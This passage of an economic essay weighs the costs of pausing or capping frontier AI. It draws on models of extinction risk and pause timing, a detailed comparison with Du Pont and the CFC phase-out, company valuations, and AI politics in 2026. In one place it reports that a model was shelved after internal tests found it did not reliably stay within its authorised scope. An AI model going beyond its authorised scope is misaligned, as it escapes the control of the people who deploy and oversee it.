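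Jones compares using AI with not using it, and acknowledges that this leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. If safety research could reduce a 4% risk to 1% within five years, people might do better to wait even if they would accept the 4% risk. Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* (2024). In 2025, Houlden reported a programming error in the code behind the first results. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases.

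Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. On that view, the acceptable risk is lower than in the table.

Stopping may not be safe either. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that if dangerous technologies already exist, further progress can help to control them, and it also makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may be high. But in an earlier draft, they applied a similar conclusion to faster progress across all technologies. A limit on frontier AI would slow one unusually dangerous technology while others, such as vaccines,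 continued to improve, so their result is only weak evidence against such a limit.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified, even ignoring future generations. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

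On these values, the larger two-year loss, 2.8% of a year's output, would be worth bearing if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, or about one chance in 3,600. If the delay also held back treatments that would have prevented 1% of deaths, it would have to reduce the risk by roughly another 0.015 points to save as many lives as those treatments would have. According to Jones, many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%. At 0.3%, a delay would have to remove only about a seventh of the risk to make up for both losses.

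This calculation assumes that people elsewhere value their lives, relative to their income, about as much as Americans do. Governments may also refuse to pay for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure.

### Adopting AI while learning about it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly different industries should adopt a technology that could be misused, when its dangers are uncertain but society can learn more about them over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up later.

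Waiting can be worthwhile, as an invented example shows. A technology would bring $10 billion in benefits a year for ten years but has a 20% chance of also causing $300 billion of irreversible damage. If companies adopt it now, the expected gain is $40 billion ($100 billion minus 20% of $300 billion). If they wait a year and find out whether it is harmful, they can reject it if it is. They lose a year's benefits, but the expected gain rises to $72 billion (80% of $90 billion).

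Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly if the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Part of the reason is that a rapidly improving technology brings most of its benefits later, so a delay at the start gives up relatively little. If only $2 billion of the $100 billion came in the first year, waiting would be worth $78 billion instead of $72 billion. A mistake also does more damage as the technology becomes more productive. If AI meets these conditions, its great economic promise is a reason for society to be more careful with it.

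Companies have too little reason to wait, because they don't bear all the harm. In the model, a rule that treats every industry the same helps but usually isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular industries. Of the four limits above, this combination is closest to a ban on particular uses.

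The argument for waiting depends on what people can learn without using the technology. If they can discover a problem with AI in hospitals only by using it there, an outright ban would mean giving up the benefits and learning very little, whereas they would learn more from a small trial.

Restrictions may also be unnecessary if companies have to pay for the harm they cause. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that legal liability works better than restrictions in many situations. This is plausible for a faulty medical chatbot, whose maker can compensate patients, but much less so for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody alive to sue it.

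### How long to wait

Researchers have studied how long developers should wait to launch advanced AI if it becomes safer in the meantime. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs that gain in safety against the other dangers people face while waiting, such as nuclear war. In the model, developers should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work would reduce the risk from launching AI by more than the year's risk from those other dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be worth taking.

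Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, counts ordinary deaths as well. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the probability *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

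(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the maximum risk is 33%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3%, the maximum falls to about 44% in Bostrom's model. It also depends on comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all. When people can wait while the risk falls, the best delay in years is

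*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ with it (1/1,400). If the result is negative, people should launch immediately. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait 9.4 years.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

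| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life with superintelligence is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Extra years gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

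Bostrom uses a *γ* of only 0.26 for additional years of healthy life, which makes 1,400 years about 14 times as valuable as 40. In Jones's model, with a *γ* of 2 for income, infinite wealth makes life only a sixth better. This difference explains much of why Bostrom accepts far higher risks than Jones does in the cases without medical benefits. Whether a large gamble on AI is worthwhile depends on whether people want AI mainly for more money or for longer lives, and on how much they would value a 500th year of life.

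Bostrom thinks safety research will progress fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence to study, and in many of the cases he considers, the best choice is to pause at that point for a few months to a few years. Such a pause would preserve most of the benefits, while a permanent cap would give up nearly everything he hopes for. He also warns that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban or push development to less careful countries.

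The strongest objections concern whose interests Bostrom counts. He deliberately leaves out future generations, which most arguments against risking extinction emphasise. He also notes that the probability of catastrophe could represent the share of the population that dies. By the same arithmetic, killing 96% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be right, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would agree, which suggests that this average is a poor guide to such decisions.

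People also care about more than the length of their own lives. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader said they wanted their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours going faster. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström strongly rejects Bostrom's case for speed, although he is 58 and his generation has relatively little time to wait.

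Gan estimates what customers would give up while an AI company made its models safer. The main example assumes that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the company first spends 7.5 months on safety research alone and continues it during development, the risk falls to 8%. Customers lose about half the value of the company's services over two years but only 4.1% over five, because the services become much more valuable later. They would lose 13% of the five-year value if the company protected people even against the possibility that safety research is about 30% less productive than expected. These figures come from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements.

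Unlike Bostrom, Gan finds that the best time for a 12-month pause is usually near the start. Early safety work protects people from every later model, and the AI in use during an early pause is less dangerous. A late pause is better only if more advanced AI makes safety research much more productive and much of the earlier research no longer applies.

Either kind of pause works only if researchers use the time well. If safety research achieved nothing, permanently slowing development by the amount in one of Gan's examples would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer living with dangerous models. They would also give up some of AI's benefits.

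## Why CFC makers could gain from a limit, and whether AI companies could

A limit that costs society money can still make some companies richer. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, opposed controls for more than a decade, then backed an international limit in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe, who studied the decision with help from Du Pont officials, argue that the company had come to expect more profit from replacing CFCs than from selling them. If AI companies also expected to profit from a limit, they might help governments agree on one.

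### A business that barely paid

The American market for CFC sprays began to collapse before the federal government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a household products company, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other consumer companies followed, putting as much as 25% of Du Pont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required labels on them. Du Pont was developing a less harmful propellant, but the market and regulators moved too fast for the company to start selling it.

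Du Pont lost a third of its CFC business after the federal ban of 1978, according to Smith (1998). The factories remained, so American producers could make far more CFCs than they could sell. A producer that raised its price would lose customers to another. Maxwell and Briscoe found that prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade.

Smith puts Du Pont's after-tax operating profit on CFCs at 1.6% of sales in the late 1970s and 3% in the early 1980s. Du Pont's CFC sales in the late 1980s are usually given as $600 million a year, and 3% of that is only $18 million.

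Those sales were about 2% of Du Pont's revenue. They are higher than the $400 million implied by Du Pont's share of world capacity, probably because they include compounds the treaty did not restrict. Joseph Glas, who ran the division that sold CFCs as Freon, described a $3 billion world market of which 70% was about to be "regulated out of existence", according to an advocacy group's case study, *Du Pont*. If 70% of Du Pont's sales were also restricted, those chemicals brought in about $420 million.

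In 1992 the company, the world's leading CFC producer, wrote that ending CFC production "would have no meaningful impact on our financial results".

### Du Pont changes sides

Du Pont knew of possible substitutes, but no customer would pay several times as much for them while CFCs were on sale. A limit would take away the cheaper option.

CFC makers could also expect better margins on the substitutes. CFCs were a commodity whose patents had expired in the 1940s. Making the new chemicals required difficult engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer companies could compete. In a hypothetical example, a company that sells 100 million kilograms of CFCs at $1.50 per kilogram with a 3% margin earns $4.5 million. If a limit reduces its sales to 40 million kilograms of a substitute at $10 per kilogram with a 10% margin, it earns $40 million.

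In June 1986 two Du Pont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario and concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level. Meanwhile, EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the industry lobbyist Kevin Fay believed strict American rules were coming unless industry acted first.

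Du Pont most wanted to avoid rules that applied only in the United States. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Du Pont therefore called in September 1986 for a worldwide limit under a UN treaty. It said that existing emissions posed no immediate hazard, but that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It added that alternatives could be on sale in volume within about five years if companies had enough incentive.

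According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Du Pont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition away from CFCs, while the EPA wanted ten. Du Pont accepted the 50% cut agreed at Montreal because it preferred this to a stricter American law, and only after US officials had assured it that the treaty would not favour European producers.

Du Pont fully reversed its position in March 1988. Three senators had reminded the company of its 1970s promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after the NASA-led panel reported that ozone was already thinning over populated areas, Du Pont announced a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The company gave no date for ending production.

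Du Pont also had tactical reasons to announce quickly. One vice-president argued that another producer would otherwise withdraw first and take the public credit. The announcement also warned customers to switch quickly. Maxwell and Briscoe think the important decision was accepting a cap in 1986, because a company that accepted a cap on a growing market was already preparing to leave it.

### Scarcity rents and the CFC tax

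Even before any substitute was ready, CFC makers could profit from a limit, because restricting supply would let them charge higher prices. The EPA gave them production quotas for free. Hembra (1989) told the US Senate in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that the agency based each company's quota on its 1986 output.

Ignoring fixed costs, a quota changes a producer's profit by

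(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *Q*₁ − (*P*₀ − *c*) × (*Q*₀ − *Q*₁)

Here *P*₀ and *Q*₀ are the price and quantity before the quota, *P*₁ and *Q*₁ are the price and quantity under it, and *c* is the cost of making one more kilogram. The first part is the extra money from every kilogram the company still sells, and the second is the profit it used to make on the kilograms it can no longer sell.

The thinner a producer's profit margin, the less it loses on the sales a quota takes away. Suppose a company sells 100 million kilograms of CFCs at $1.50 per kilogram, and each kilogram costs $1.45 to make. If a quota halves its sales and the price doubles to $3, the company gains $75 million on what it still sells and loses $2.5 million on what it doesn't, so its profit rises from $5 million to $77.5 million. A price rise of just five cents would have kept its profit at $5 million.

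The EPA estimated that American producers could make an extra $7.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. An earlier EPA estimate, cited in Nangle's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), was $2 billion to $5.7 billion over the 11 years from 1989, or $180 million to $520 million a year. At the top of that range, the extra profits each year would have roughly equalled everything American companies earned in a year from selling CFCs before the treaty.

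Nangle objected that the government was rewarding the companies that had caused the problem and had fought earlier rules. He also worried that the high profits would give those companies a reason to delay substitutes, since the profits would disappear once substitutes went on sale. Steed replied that Du Pont expected no windfall and that taking money from producers would slow their research. The EPA considered charging fees or auctioning the quotas, but feared that a court would treat either as a tax, which only Congress can impose.

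Congress enacted a tax on CFCs in 1989, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. The tax started in 1990 at $1.37 a pound, and ILSR reports that it had reached $3.10 by 1995.

A tax this large can remove all the rent. If the quota alone raised the price from 69 cents a pound to $1.69, producers would earn an extra dollar a pound. With the tax, buyers would have to pay $2.06 for producers to receive just the original 69 cents. At that price, buyers would want less than the quota allows, so the quota would not raise the price and producers would earn nothing extra from it.

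This seems to be roughly what happened. Hoerner, who studied the tax, found that it helped cut production well below the treaty's limit. Producers who made less than their quotas probably earned little from scarcity. The treaty's freeze had also been in force for only six months when the tax began. According to Smith, Du Pont had already decided not to raise prices as far as it could, because it wanted to keep its customers for the substitutes.

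The larger gain was in selling substitutes for CFCs, and the producers were competing for that market. Du Pont spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and had invested over $500 million by 1993. ICI was spending about $83 million, and Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, planned to spend $250 million over ten years. A company that held back its substitute to protect its CFC profits would have lost its customers to a competitor.

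Companies that support a limit because they expect to profit from it can be wrong, and Du Pont probably gained less than it had hoped. Electronics makers stopped using CFCs without buying a replacement chemical, and in 1990 Congress also restricted some of the substitutes. In the early 1990s forecasters expected HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, to sell for $4 to $12 a pound, but by 2022 it cost about $3 in bulk, even though general prices had risen a great deal, according to Yurek (2022), in *Hearing on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*.

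The industry nevertheless asked for a limit again. American manufacturers spent more than a decade seeking a worldwide limit on HFCs, which don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. Yurek, who represented makers of cooling equipment, told the Senate that American companies held patents on the next generation of refrigerants, and that each year the United States delayed ratifying the limit helped foreign competitors because those patents were running out. He cited an industry-backed forecast that ratification would add $6 billion a year to American net exports.

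### Did Du Pont follow the science?

Du Pont's own explanation is that it kept its promise to act once the evidence was good enough. It later told Congress that it had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally" in 1988, more than two years before governments agreed to a phase-out. One of its managers testified that nobody mentioned the financial effects during the week of the decision.

The timing supports Du Pont more than its critics tend to admit. CFCs had earned very little since the late 1970s, and the company had known about possible substitutes since 1980. If profit were the whole explanation, Du Pont could have asked for a limit years earlier. Instead it stopped funding research on substitutes and opposed new rules. The discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation that followed changed the situation in 1985 and 1986.

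But science alone can't explain why companies with access to the same studies wanted different things. European producers still sold much of their output for spray cans. Spray-can makers could switch to cheap hydrocarbons, as Americans had done, and would then not need an expensive new chemical. The European companies accepted only a limit that left room for some growth.

Du Pont's spending also suggests that it was waiting for a market for substitutes as well as scientific evidence. Smith found that until the treaty was signed, the company spent less than half as much relative to sales on research into substitutes as on research in general. It was still making CFCs in 1995, although it had cut production by 75% since 1986 and said the US government had asked it to continue.

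The two explanations are compatible. The ozone hole convinced Du Pont that a limit was coming, and perhaps that the world needed one, and the company could afford to agree because so little profit was at stake. Some writers, including Mostafa Tolba of the UN, also cited expired patents as a motive, but those had run out some 40 years earlier and can't explain a decision made in 1986.

### What AI companies could gain

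AI companies could gain from a limit that kept out new competitors. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that to enter the market, a company would already need tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and several billion dollars a year to run them. They propose that a government limit the computation companies use and let them trade allowances.

The effect on competition would depend on who received the allowances. Under a method called grandfathering, company *i* gets

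*A*ᵢ = *γ* × *H*ᵢ

where *H*ᵢ is the amount it used in the past and *γ* is a fraction below 1. If *γ* is 0.8, a company that used 100 units gets 80, while a new company gets none and has to buy them from its rivals. This is close to how the EPA distributed CFC quotas, and it would create scarcity rents in the same way.

Bornstein and Bedi want their system to help smaller companies, and they note that grandfathering gives companies little reason to invest in efficiency. The usual alternative bases a company's allowances on its current output and on a standard for how efficiently it should produce that output. New companies could then earn allowances by finding customers.

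A limit could also save the leading companies money on developing new models. Suppose two companies each spend $30 billion a year on development only to keep up with each other. If both stopped, each would save that money without losing customers to the other. Neither can safely stop alone, and competition law may prevent them from agreeing to stop together. A government limit would let both stop at the same time without an agreement between them.

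A cap on AI training, however, would limit how capable models can be without making AI scarce. The Montreal Protocol limited the quantity of CFCs produced, so the price per kilogram could rise. Under a training cap, companies could still sell as many answers from a model as customers wanted. Weaker competitors would eventually reach the cap, and then all companies would be selling nearly the same product.

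The price of using older models has already fallen steeply, partly because many companies learned to make equally good ones. Under a permanent cap, the price of the best models allowed would probably fall in a similar way. The leading AI companies would then be selling a commodity at a thin margin, the position Du Pont wanted to escape. They could avoid this only if the cap came with other barriers, such as licences or limits on chips, that kept the number of sellers small.

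Du Pont also had new products to sell in place of CFCs. The closest equivalent in AI would be safety. If regulators blocked powerful models that lacked adequate safeguards, as Amodei has proposed, a company with better safeguards could sell powerful models while its rivals were blocked. That advantage might be worth a great deal, but not under a cap that stopped every company from building such models.

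### What AI companies would lose

Losing all its CFC sales would have cut Du Pont's revenue by only 2%, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have almost no business other than AI. Investors in the two AI companies are also paying mostly for expected profit from models that don't exist yet, and a strict limit would prevent those models from being built.

How much a limit would reduce an AI company's value depends on how long it lasts. Nearly all of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value lies in future profits. As a rough estimate, if investors discount those profits at 10% a year, a limit that delays all of them by one year would reduce the company's value by about 9%, to $1.36 trillion. Under a permanent cap, suppose Anthropic stops developing better models, earns $20 billion in profit next year, and increases its profit by 4% a year after that. It would then be worth $20 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.04), or about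 $330 billion.

| Limit on all companies | Fall in Anthropic's value | Share of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay | $16 billion | 1% |
| 90-day delay | $35 billion | 2% |
| Two-year delay | $260 billion | 17% |
| Ten-year delay | $920 billion | 61% |
| Permanent cap | $1.2 trillion | 78% |

The figures for delays are probably too high, because the company could keep selling its existing models and would save on development. The figure for the permanent cap could be too low if competition drove prices down. But the $20 billion already includes the savings from ending the race. The $90 billion profit needed to justify today's valuation is more than Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace.

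Google, Microsoft and Meta look more like Du Pont, because they have large, profitable businesses that don't depend on building better models. Google might even welcome a slower pace, since AI answers are taking visits away from its search engine. But these companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, and a cap would leave them with more computing power than they need.

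### What AI companies did in 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). In November, Amodei proposed the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

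Given the table, one would expect companies looking after their own interests to take these positions. A 90-day delay for everybody costs Anthropic little and keeps rivals from taking advantage of its caution, much as a treaty protected Du Pont from European competitors. Amodei rejects the long pauses that would cost his company most. But he also gives reasons unrelated to its share price, including the danger of letting authoritarian states get ahead, and an executive who sincerely believed them would propose the same law.

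Steps a company takes alone are better evidence of its motives, because they bring no scarcity rent and may lose it customers to competitors. Anthropic, for example, put off training its next model. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's revenue then levelled off, although the shelved release may not have been the reason.

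Even these decisions made some commercial sense, because business customers do not want an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, and releasing one could have led to lawsuits or stricter rules. The decisions suggest that the companies will give up some revenue when they see a specific danger in a specific model, but they are weak evidence of whether the companies would accept a cap on models in general.

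Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Economics alone does not easily explain this position, because Meta earns its money from advertising and should find a limit easier to bear than Anthropic or OpenAI would. The position makes more sense if Meta expects to catch up with the leaders and thinks they would set the terms of a coordinated slowdown, but Zuckerberg may also think the danger is smaller.

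OpenAI has also lobbied for regulation, calling in September for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Du Pont's history is a reason to read such requests closely. It too asked for rules when it thought they were unavoidable, and it preferred a gradual treaty to a fast American phase-out. Its support was still useful, because once the largest producer had conceded that substitutes were possible within about five years, other companies found it much harder to argue that a phase-out was impractical.

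Du Pont moved from accepting a freeze to accepting a full phase-out in less than two years, and each step left it with a product to sell. An AI company that moved from accepting a 90-day delay to accepting a permanent cap would give up most of its value, with no obvious replacement. Support from AI companies could therefore help governments agree on short delays and safety requirements. For a long pause or a permanent cap, governments would probably have to overcome the companies' opposition or compensate them.

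## Governments, investors and voters with a stake in AI growth

Many people own shares in AI companies through their pensions, towns collect taxes from data centres, and governments count on AI for economic growth. Like the companies themselves, they all have some reason to resist a limit on AI, and most of them had much less at stake in CFCs.

### Growth and tax revenue

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest since late 2023. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026) lists how much each part of the economy contributed.

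| Component | Contribution to growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.78 |
| Fixed investment | 2.10 |
| Change in inventories | 1.64 |
| Government spending | 0.97 |
| Exports minus imports | −3.21 |

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent U.S. growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). If that estimate holds for the third quarter, AI investment accounted for about 30% of that quarter's growth.

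However, America imports much of its AI equipment, and buying imports leaves GDP unchanged. When a company imports a $40,000 chip, statisticians add $40,000 to investment and subtract $40,000 for the import. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* cites Russian analysts who calculate that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 points off growth, and it wrongly concludes that AI investment is holding the American economy back. AI construction raises GDP only by what Americans produce themselves, such as software and buildings. If Slok's 1.3 points include imported chips, the real contribution is smaller.

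Politicians mostly cite the headline growth figure. "The country is doing unbelievably well," Trump said after the first estimate for the quarter, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. If a limit stopped data-centre construction, growth would visibly fall within months, but no economic statistic would record a lower risk of catastrophe.

Du Pont itself estimated that goods that depended on CFCs made up about 0.5% of US GDP. Even if their output had grown by 10% in a year, they would have added only 0.05 percentage points to GDP growth.

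Tax revenue from AI is still modest. If the US government taxed all of Nvidia's current profit at the 21% corporate rate, it would collect about $55 billion a year, roughly 1% of federal revenue. The government earned more from restricting CFCs than from the CFC industry. At 1986 levels of use, the 1990 tax on CFCs would have raised about $1 billion a year, twice what American producers had been earning in sales.

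### Share prices and pension savings

On 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won midterm elections across the country, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4%. Investors feared that the results would lead governments to force pauses in data-centre construction, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*. Someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the index lost $4,400. Nvidia, roughly 7% of the index, fell 9.3%, which accounted for about a seventh of the drop. South Korea's main index, which depends heavily on memory-chip makers, fell 5.3%.

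Trump blamed the Democrats for the fall in share prices. "Your 401(k)s have, therefore, dropped," he wrote, referring to retirement accounts that many Americans hold (CBN's *US Stock Markets Plunge by Trillions as Data Center Fears Grow*). He was at most partly right. Investors already knew most of the results on Wednesday, when the market had its best day in three months, and they had worried for months about high share prices and the cost of borrowing. But any government that proposes a limit on AI should expect its opponents to blame it the next time shares fall.

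CFCs brought in about 2% of Du Pont's revenue and a smaller share of its profit. If investors had written off the whole CFC business in one day, Du Pont's shares should have fallen by less than 2%, and few savers would have noticed.

Trump has also intervened directly on behalf of Nvidia, the largest AI chip company. In November, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trump and his vice-president then pressed the board to reinstate Huang, and it did. Trump is close to Huang, so the share price may not have been his main concern.

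### Jobs and local investment

Data centres bring a town a lot of money but few permanent jobs. Oracle said that its campus in Abilene, Texas, would provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100, as Kern (2026) notes in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. Oracle also said that Abilene would collect about $30 million a year, even after a tax break. That is around $230 for each of the city's roughly 130,000 residents.

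Some residents have still lost money. Rents in Abilene are up nearly 50%. A tenant whose rent rose from $1,000 to $1,500 a month would pay $6,000 more a year, far more than their share of the city's new revenue. The same increase would give a landlord a reason to want more data centres.

The jobs argument against limits was arguably stronger for CFCs than it is for AI. Du Pont said in 1975 that 200,000 Americans worked in industries directly relevant to CFCs. Most of those jobs could continue with a different chemical, though. A limit on AI could likewise let people keep running existing data centres, but it might end a lot of construction work. Texas, Ohio and Georgia would lose the most, because they have more than 40% of the new data centres planned in the United States, according to CBN.

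Plans overstate what is at stake, though. Companies have asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the Texas grid, more than five times its record peak demand. The head of the state's utility regulator expects much of it will never arrive.

### National growth strategies

Governments also expect AI to make their countries richer and more powerful. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution", according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. Four days earlier, the United States and nine partner countries had signed a declaration on protecting AI and its supply chains. The IMF's highest estimate is that AI would make the world economy about 8% larger after ten years.

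The stake that governments, investors and voters have in AI growth had only a weak counterpart in the case of CFCs. The Soviet Union had unfinished CFC plants, and developing countries wanted cheap refrigeration. The Montreal Protocol made exceptions for both.

Such exceptions would be harder to make for AI. A country's refrigerators are just as useful if its neighbour has more of them, but governments want AI partly to get ahead of one another. If a treaty gave one major power ten extra years to develop frontier AI, its rivals would see that as a ten-year head start.

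### How the stake grows

The longer companies build on a technology, the more people lose if a government restricts it. Debt spreads the potential losses to lenders. Suppose a company borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre, and a limit then reduces the building's value to $7 billion. The owners lose their whole $2 billion. If the company has no other way to repay its loans, the lenders lose $1 billion, so they too have a reason to oppose the limit. If the limit had come before construction, neither the owners nor the lenders would have lost this money.

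Technology companies borrowed huge sums for AI over the past year, according to Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*, so the amount a limit would put at risk can rise quickly. Suppose companies buy $700 billion of equipment at the end of one year and $1 trillion at the end of the next, and each purchase loses value evenly over six years. A limit that made this equipment useless would wipe out $700 billion of value right after the first purchase, but about $1.6 trillion right after the second.

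But if companies then stopped buying, less than half of that $1.6 trillion would be left after three years. Chips lose their value much faster than the machines that used CFCs, some of which ran for decades. Changes in how companies work may last longer. For example, an insurer that has spent five years without claims clerks can't easily go back to employing them.

The growing stake in AI is a reason to act early, though acting early is difficult in other ways. The CFC industry had been growing for half a century by the time the ozone hole persuaded governments to limit CFCs. Governments could still act because they let people keep their old equipment. A cap on AI training that left existing models in use would work in a similar way.

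Governments could also set a limit early and let it take effect later. If they announced a limit well above what today's models can do, it would disrupt little existing business, and lenders could account for it before financing the next data centre. This would work only if investors believed governments would keep the limit once companies reached it.

### How governments argued in 2026

The US government spent much of the year arguing against strict rules. In December 2025, Trump had signed an order to challenge state AI laws, although the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against freezing such laws for ten years (Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*).

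On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, staff to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to enforce corrections. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

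In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, which has until early February 2027 to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, said the force was considering requiring companies to report incidents, but without "holding people back" from developing AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

After the midterms, Trump told *60 Minutes* that he did not mind safety rules as long as they did not put the United States at a serious disadvantage to China (Refresher's *Trump mění postoj k umělé inteligenci*). In Shenzhen, he said he opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not let anyone "stifle" the technology. The two statements are compatible if he would accept rules that put little burden on developers, such as incident reports, but not ones that slow development. That is what we would expect from the economic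 argument, although in the interview he was more concerned about China than about growth.

Trump's government restricts the AI business when it sees an advantage over China. In November it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips through data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Such a rule can reduce American chip makers' sales, but the government seems more willing to accept losses when a rival is likely to lose more.

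Congress may push for stricter rules after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Lau and colleagues report that one Democrat is rewriting a bill to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Trump could veto such a bill, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

The European Union has postponed some of its binding rules on AI. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, were due to take effect in August 2026. A law that entered into force in July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

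The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which take effect on 2 December 2026. The EU delayed duties that would burden many ordinary businesses but quickly banned something with little legitimate value. Neither decision is much evidence of whether the EU would accept a cap on frontier models, because the high-risk duties mainly govern how people use AI.

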